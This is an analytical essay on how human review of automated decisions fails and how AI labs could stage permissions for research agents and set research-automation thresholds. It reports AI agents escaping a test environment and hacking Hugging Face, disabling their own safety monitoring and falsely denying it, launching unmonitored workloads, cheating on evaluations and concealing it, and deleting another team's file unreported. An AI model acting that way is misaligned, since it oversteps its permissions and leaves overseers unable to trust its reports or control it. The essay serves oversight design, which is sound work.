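Both Boeing's representatives and the FAA's engineers had weak authority. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported perceiving "undue pressure". FAA managers overruled their own engineers on another 737 MAX safety question, about rudder cables. The FAA was also short of competence and time, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, some of them new to the work. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its tone is harsh, but the inspector general also concluded that Boeing's structure did not make the representatives independent enough.

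HSToday reports that the FAA kept the decisions on design changes for itself when it recertified the 737 MAX in 2020. But a Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had still inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Having the regulator make the decision itself does little if the company can still influence the evidence.

Timing the reviews could have revealed the problem at Cigna, but not at the FAA, where an engineer could spend weeks carefully reviewing a file that left out the ten-second test.

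### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a rule requiring a human reviewer can do harm even when everyone follows it. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Some forbid decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can satisfy by having a person click to approve them. Others leave the final decision to a person, but people are poor at judging when to override the machine. Police in London overestimated by a factor of three how often a facial recognition system's matches were correct, and American judges often jailed defendants whom algorithms had recommended releasing. Seven of the documents call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely.

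Green's second point is that the rule helps the system's owner. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm it might otherwise have had to abandon, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When that person misses one, they take the blame instead of the officials who chose the algorithm. Green would keep people involved, but before agencies start using an algorithm, he wants them to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval.

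There is decent evidence that oversight sometimes does work. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores families for risk. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses from a medical model called AMIE. They usually caught the fabrications, and the cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. (An error that no cardiologist noticed wouldn't be in the 6.5%.)

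Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is too strong as a general rule, because specialists who have the full case can sometimes do it. His second point still holds, because requiring a reviewer doesn't ensure that the reviewer is a specialist with the full case. An AI lab that cites human approval as a reason to automate more of its research should have to show how many faults its approvers catch.

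### Deskilling and the EU's Article 14

The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, weakens oversight as AI improves. People move from doing a task to checking the machine's work, but checking depends on expertise that they used to maintain by doing the task. It asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out.

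The argument is plausible, although the lawyer is hypothetical. In the mammography results, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. If radiologists gain that experience by reading images unaided, a hospital that gives AI to every trainee may end up with fewer people who can resist its wrong suggestions. The usual remedy is regular practice without the machine, such as pilots flying without autopilot. AI labs could have researchers regularly debug code and design experiments without AI, though this would slow their work somewhat.

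The European Union's AI Act includes rules meant to ensure competent human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that overseers can understand what they can and cannot do, interpret their output, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

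That covers three of the four conditions, but not time. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee, so the employer decides how much time the person has for each. The awareness requirement is also optimistic. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 is at most a model for how a lab might govern its own research agents.

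### Designs that keep review real

Several features can make a reviewer harder to turn into a rubber stamp, though the evidence for them is uneven.

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer doesn't prevent them from deferring to it, but it does leave a record of their unaided judgment that a supervisor can compare with the final decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than themselves, and no clear reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

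**Planted errors.** Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then displays a notice that the weapon was fake and logs whether the screener caught it. This keeps screeners looking for something they would otherwise almost never see, and it gives managers a detection rate. The mammography experiment and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used the same method. Approval records alone would not have shown how much either group of reviewers missed.

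**Caseload caps.** US law allows a laboratory worker to screen at most 100 Pap smears for cervical cancer in a day, over no less than eight hours, which works out to nearly five minutes per smear. A supervisor must also recheck at least a tenth of the smears the worker called normal. Congress acted in 1988 after reports that overworked screeners were missing cancers. A cap of 100 a day would have limited the Cigna director to about 4,000 denials in two months. Caps give reviewers time to review each case carefully, but someone still has to check that they do.

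**Minimum review times.** With a one-minute minimum, the same director's 121,000 denials would have taken about 2,000 hours, more than one person can work in two months. A minimum helps expose impossible workloads but does little to make reviewers pay attention, since they can leave the file open and do something else.

**Written reasons.** In its first letter in the vitamin D case, Cigna said only that the test was not "medically necessary", which gave the patient little to argue with. Its second letter gave a specific reason that anyone could see was circular. Reasons help most when someone outside the decision reads them. They have to be the reviewer's own, because machine-generated explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers, and a reviewer can now ask a chatbot to write a convincing paragraph in seconds.

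### What carries over to AI research

Much of this applies directly to an AI lab. Its managers can cap how many agent-written changes each person approves, plant faults to test whether reviewers catch them, and avoid rewarding reviewers for speed. They can also watch for what happened at the FAA, which delegated more of the checking as the approval date approached. Anyone who knows of a worrying test result should be required to report it to the person who signs off.

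These fields differ from AI research mainly because their decisions mostly have a right answer. A biopsy can settle whether a mammogram showed cancer, and an outside doctor can reread a claim. AI research often has no such check, so a lab can't calculate how often its reviewers are wrong about the decisions that matter most. It can test reviewers by planting faults, but only faults it already understands, such as test questions that leaked into the training data or a comparison that favors the new method. A reviewer who catches all of these could still approve a bad line of research.

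Experience may also protect reviewers less in AI research than in radiology. A radiologist's knowledge of breast tissue stays useful for a whole career, but a researcher's sense of where a model tends to go wrong may be out of date when the next model arrives a few months later.

Independent review is also harder to achieve inside an AI lab. The FAA was a separate agency with the legal power to refuse Boeing a certificate, and it still gave in. A lab's reviewer works for the same company as the manager who wants to launch, and usually has no regulator to back up a refusal.

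## Giving AI research agents more freedom in stages

Under staged autonomy, people check everything an AI system does at first, then check less as it builds a good record. A medical pilot in Utah has unusually explicit rules for when people may check less.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah let a company called Nolla Health use an AI system to write first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from a preapproved list of creams and other topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

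Physician review loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes in the company's words. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. From the 101st to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ABC News puts the sample at 10% of each month's prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews.

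To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use the AI for anything outside its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change to that proposal.

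The 95% requirement looks too easy. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, according to Nolla, clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A physician who sees the AI's choice first will also be inclined to agree with it. For another Utah pilot, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the state's Department of Commerce sets a stricter requirement of more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

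State approval gives the scheme an outside authority, which AI labs mostly lack, but the state is not a neutral judge because its AI office exists partly to clear regulatory barriers for new products. An earlier pilot lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot in April 2026. The state has since added more pilots, though Nolla worked with the medical board before launching its own.

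### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

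| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

So a system that fails 3% of the time could still have a perfect record with 100 patients. If those failures caused serious harm, that rate would be unacceptable for an acne treatment. The pilot is still reasonable because doctors have decades of evidence that these treatments rarely cause serious harm. Most of the assurance comes from the short list of drugs, and the record adds a little.

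Even the 3% bound is too optimistic for some kinds of failure. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, so the absence of injuries is weak evidence of what the AI would have done alone. Only the next 400 patients provide much evidence about injuries, so the bound after 500 patients is about 0.75%. The agreement requirement also allows some failures. A system that disagrees with physicians in 5 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

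The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a fraction *d*, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*nd*). In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that detection rate, 500 cases with no detected failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 4.4%.

In the third stage, the purpose of sampling changes to detecting when the system gets worse. If a software update made 10 of a month's 1,000 prescriptions wrong, a 10% sample would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 10.

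### Why the record means less for a research agent

Acne patients are close to independent trials of a single task. An agent's research tasks differ far more from one another, and the similar ones are often too similar to count as independent trials. If 500 successful tasks all came from ten projects, and the tasks within each project were nearly identical, the agent has passed only about ten independent tests. The upper bound after ten clean trials is 26%. Those trials are also weak evidence of how the agent would do on an eleventh project of a new kind.

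The bound also counts every failure equally, whether an agent wastes an afternoon of computing or corrupts the data for the lab's next big model. A lab might tolerate the first kind in 1% of tasks but the second in fewer than one in 10,000. Showing that the second kind is that rare would take about 30,000 tasks without one. If each task takes a person an hour to check, checking them all would take about 15 people a year.

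An agent might also behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Nothing suggests Nolla's system knows which stage of the pilot it is in, but a research agent might well know, since it can read the lab's code and documents, and Mythos Preview sometimes seemed to recognise Anthropic's tests. If a model behaves differently under full review, even thousands of reviewed tasks may not show how it will behave once people check only a sample. A lab can reduce this problem by choosing the sample at random and keeping agents from finding out what people will check, though it's hard to be sure this has worked.

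Audits can also miss a lot. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 records of AI models attempting hacking exercises. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it. Earlier audits of logs from the same benchmark had found rates of 0.3% and 3.4%. The audits covered different runs, and probably different models, so careless auditing doesn't explain the whole gap. But a lab that relied on one of the earlier audits could have promoted a model with a serious cheating problem.

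Finally, models are replaced too quickly for this kind of schedule. Nolla's first two stages take at least twelve weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, dated November 17, less than eleven weeks later. On Utah's timetable, the first model would still have been in the second stage when its replacement arrived. A lab could let the new model inherit the old one's permissions, but the record behind them would belong to a different system. Starting again with each model would be safer but would slow the lab down considerably. As a compromise, the lab could let a new model inherit permissions for cheap, reversible actions once it passes its predecessor's tests, and start the record again for everything else.

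### A ladder of research permissions

An AI lab can adapt the same scheme by ranking permissions according to how much damage a failure could do and how hard it would be to undo. The requirements here are illustrative, and a lab would need to set its own numbers.

| The agent may… | What should open this step | What should close it |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, papers and logs | It works without outside network access and leaves planted passwords alone | It uses a password nobody gave it, or opens files it has no permission to read |
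| Propose experiments | Researchers who don't know who wrote the proposals rate its ideas about as highly as their colleagues' | It leaves out results that count against a proposal |
| Run small experiments | In several hundred reviewed runs, its reports match the raw logs, and other people can repeat a sample of the results | It misreports a result or gets around its computing limit |
| Change shared code | Its changes cause few problems over several months, and its reviewers catch most planted faults | It weakens a test or a permission without approval |
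| Launch large training runs | It accurately predicts the results of earlier large runs, and a person approves each new plan | The run departs from the approved plan |
| Change training methods or monitoring | No record is enough; a person approves each change | It tries to make a change without approval |

The rule of three is useful for the cheaper steps. An agent can run several hundred small experiments in a few days, and the lab can confine it so that a bad one does little damage. Large training runs are too rare for this. After an agent has launched ten of them safely, the lab still has that 26% upper bound on the failure rate, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the agent's forecasts were right and whether an automatic stop works.

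Changing the monitoring is different because if an agent breaks the system that reports its mistakes, its record will look better afterwards. More months without an alarm would then be as much a reason for suspicion as for trust. Changes to training have a related problem, since a fault could shape the next model, which may later help to check the work. The last step should therefore stay closed however good the agent's record is. This is a drawback for labs, because improving the training of models is a large part of what they want research agents for.

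One objection to staged access is that a capable model with bad goals could behave well at every stage until it had enough access to do real harm. A good record can't rule this out, which is a reason to keep limits on what agents can reach even after promotion and to treat the record as only one part of the evidence. The stages are still useful because ordinary incompetence and carelessness do show up in a record, and these have already caused many problems.

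### How OpenAI describes its own stages

OpenAI has two public goals that resemble successive stages. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it aimed to build an "automated research intern", followed by a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI now says it has the intern, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) describes as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction. The automated researcher would work under human supervision.

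The change from "direction" to "supervision" is a big one, because a supervisor might only watch the agent choose tasks that a director would have chosen for it. In the ladder's terms, the intern runs experiments and changes code, and the researcher would presumably also decide which experiments are worth running. Both goals describe what a system can do, but permission to use it that way should also depend on how often it fails, how badly, and whether people notice. OpenAI's staff were still stepping in during many of the longer tasks in mid-2026, so the AI was far from needing only a sample check.

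OpenAI has also published a real case of demotion, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. The company trained an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI first gave staff limited, monitored access, during which the model behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring.

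That is roughly how staged autonomy should work. The first stage was small enough for people to spot the problem, and the model had to pass new tests before it got its access back. The episode also shows that passing the original tests was weak evidence. OpenAI adds that each of the model's steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A lab that counts 500 approved steps as 500 successes could therefore badly overestimate the agent. It should count whole tasks instead and judge each by its outcome.

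### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident came in July 2026. OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The Next Web notes that the agents declined to manipulate people into helping them, but they ignored other limits. OpenAI has since discovered several similar hacking incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

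This kind of test is supposed to come before a promotion, when the agent has the least freedom. The test therefore needs strong containment, and a ladder that restricts agents only once testing is over does so too late. Government testers have had trouble too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In an evaluation begun in late July, the institute found 19 cases of models going beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

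In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish the job, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet.

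Both agents had access to change code and used it to change monitoring. The steps of a ladder are only separate if the lab's systems enforce the separation. Telling an agent to leave monitoring alone is not enough, because one of these agents had been told exactly that. Kouremetis found that a strongly worded warning against cheating was also not enough. It cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

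The response to the two cases was also slow by design. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI gave neither case its top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and that nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI had also seen several cases of a monitored agent launching unmonitored workloads. It has since told its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require every category of workload to have a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to automatically shut down any that fall short.

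### Cheating rates and rules for demotion

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, published figures that help in setting such rules. It measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case where an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

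The tests cover 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. The scores of the 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a model cheated at the same rate in a lab, its chance of completing a run of tasks without cheating would be:

| Model | Cheating rate | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
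| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% | 45% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 66% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If reviewers caught the cheating, a rule requiring 100 clean tasks would stop most of these models, and a rule requiring 500 would stop nearly all of them, including the best. Models may cheat less often in everyday work, since a test of cheating has to offer chances to cheat. But an average can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%.

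Cheating rates differ widely between models, which is a good reason to tie permissions to a particular model. A lab that switches some of its agents to a cheaper model could raise the cheating rate many times over without changing anything else.

These rates also make it unworkable to demote an agent after any single failure. At 0.8%, a lab that ran 10,000 tasks a day would see about 80 cases of cheating daily. It would either demote its agents constantly or, more likely, stop enforcing the rule. A workable rule would demote the model when its rate of minor failures over recent tasks rises above a limit set in advance. Disabling monitoring, breaking out of a restricted environment, and giving a person a false account of either should lead to demotion the first time they happen. False accounts matter because a lab can't rely on an agent's own report to find out what it did.

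Demotion should apply to every copy of the model and to any agents those copies have launched, since they probably share the fault. It should happen automatically, and people should decide afterwards whether to restore access. To regain its permissions, the model should have to pass tests based on the incident, as OpenAI's long-running model did, and then complete a new set of fully reviewed tasks.

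Competition makes it harder to move agents down a stage than up. Once agents do several workdays of work for each researcher, suspending one model could stop most of a lab's experiments while its rivals carry on. Managers would have a strong incentive to call a serious failure minor, or to decide that a new version has already fixed it. Nolla needs the state's written approval to move up a stage. A lab that sets its own rules could at least write down in advance which events count as serious, and give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the research schedule.

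## Research-automation thresholds in the labs' safety frameworks

A lab can also set limits for the whole company. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with thresholds for AI research automation.

The labs' safety frameworks were originally conceived as promises of the form "if our models can do X, we will do Y first". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's current policy is much looser.

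### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8 gives two ways to meet the research-automation threshold. The first is the company's models being able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating research.

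Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects double the normal rate of progress, or two years' worth in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times, then double progress is a gain of about 81 times. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

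Anthropic has reworded this threshold several times and lists the changes in a version history (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On February 10, 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. In April it clarified that "doubling" means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which is much easier to double.

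The changes removed the level that Anthropic was closest to reaching, though there may be good reasons for each of them. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

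Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do ambitious research on security, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not steal its models and even its own chief executive could not misuse them. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with evidence of their own safety.

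Anthropic won't commit to following those recommendations on its own, for the same reason it gives against pausing on its own. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. But if every lab reasons this way, the threshold won't slow any of them down. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

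The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two in its 2025 versions.

| Level | What a model must do to reach it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
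| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Contribute to AI progress that is substantially faster than historical rates | Security against criminal groups and insiders |
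| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security against most attacks by leading states |

OpenAI's Critical level is the only one of these thresholds that triggers a halt, and it is set very high. Its definition includes a fivefold speed-up, far more than the doubling in Anthropic's. If OpenAI's research accelerated gradually, it could reach three or four times its 2024 pace without meeting that part of the definition.

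Both companies start with tests of research and engineering skill. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each danger level so that it examines a model more closely before the model is dangerous. Internal safety councils approve the response. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has also planned to review the safety case before a large-scale internal deployment of a model at these levels. Most of the risk from research automation arises in internal deployment, when a lab uses a model for its own work.

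OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to say so publicly and to stay more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the measures in its own framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

In 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5 below its High level and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below both of its levels, but both companies have since released much stronger models. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were delegating so much work to agents that each researcher seemed to have something close to a capable assistant, though the agents often needed help with longer tasks. Declaring that a model had reached the High level would not slow OpenAI's research, because that level requires only better security.

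### How to measure a research speed-up

Benchmarks are the simplest evidence, but the strongest models now complete nearly every task on many of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks 50% of the time, but the uncertainty range reached 60 hours because the test had too few tasks that the model failed. Adding 50 harder tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time.

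Benchmarks can also give different impressions of the same model. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased Anthropic model, known as Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capabilities, it was ahead by only about a month of normal progress.

Staff surveys are cheap and quick, and they cover real work. Power users at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of 2 times from Claude Opus 4.5, and a mean of more than 3, according to a forum post by wunan. The answers depend heavily on the question. When METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks that otherwise wouldn't have been worth their time.

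In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 researchers to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

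In principle, the best way to measure the speed-up from AI is a controlled trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without, assigned at random, and their times are compared. METR reported in February 2026 that its latest trial had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who refuse are probably those who gain the most, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up. It is also difficult to time tasks when a developer runs several agents at once.

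Another approach is to infer the speed-up from output. In July 2026, METR published an analysis of what an eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic implies about its researchers' productivity. The implied speed-up is much less than eightfold, because research needs more than code. If coding counts for a third of a researcher's output, and the rest is no easier than before, eight times as much code only doubles the total (8^(1/3) = 2).

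The last method is to measure progress in AI capabilities directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so scores that rise faster mean faster progress. The index reflects everything that affects progress, whether or not AI caused it. Epoch AI found that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that labs turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A faster rise is therefore not enough to show that automation sped up progress.

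### Why a fourfold gain in staff output need not double progress

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with the model. It also estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes both claims.

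Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects first that Anthropic didn't explain what "four times" means. It could mean that everyone works as if they had four hours for every hour worked, including for meetings and thinking. It could mean that the company is as productive as if it had hired four times as many people, which is a much smaller gain, since people in large teams slow each other down. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is an even weaker claim if much of that work was only worth doing because AI made it quick. Redwood guessed that staff were working about 1.55 times as fast in the first sense.

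Even a true fourfold speed-up would be diluted twice on its way to AI progress. Researchers who think four times as fast still have to run their experiments on the same number of chips. Redwood estimates that progress in algorithms grows with the speed of staff raised to the power 0.55, so four times the speed gives about 2.15 times the progress. Better algorithms, in turn, account for only about two-thirds of AI progress, and the remaining third comes from training with more computing power, which faster staff don't provide. Overall progress is then

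(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times the normal rate.

Redwood is unsure of the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The range makes a large difference:

| Exponent | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times | 3.7 times |

None of these is close to the 40 times that Anthropic's estimate implied. If Anthropic believed the fourfold figure, then by Redwood's best guess it was already close to its own threshold. If it didn't, it should have said so, because outsiders couldn't use the model and had almost no other direct evidence about it.

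Redwood also criticises Anthropic for arguing that earlier models would have caused any acceleration visible at the time, and that it therefore would not count against Mythos Preview. If weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The best outside measurement so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

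METR compared recent scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

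Recent unreleased models make it harder to argue that this result reflects a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that one could argue this if only public models were counted.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is correct, part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low.

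METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

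Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The public case therefore depends heavily on METR's judgment, which deserves some weight because METR had little to gain from the result and published its doubts.

By Redwood's formula, progress at 1.7 times the old rate implies that staff are working nearly four times as fast, which is what Anthropic had reported for an earlier model. Redwood was right that Anthropic hadn't supported its number, but Redwood's own guess of 1.55 may have gone out of date quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a full doubling and gets a higher figure, perhaps 10 times, partly because easy ideas run out sooner when research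 goes faster. She stresses that this is very uncertain.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. The central estimate there was a speedup of just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private figures.

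In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that Anthropic already has.

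Cotra has a good case, because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed, and it requires only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below 2, and the lower figure for all developers is another reason for caution.

Measurements of the rate of progress are too imprecise for a threshold at exactly 2. They are also slow, because a change in the trend becomes clear only after several new models. If a lab needs a year of results to confirm that the rate has doubled, it will make two years' worth of progress at the old rate while it waits. A threshold at 1.5 would give earlier warning but also more false alarms.

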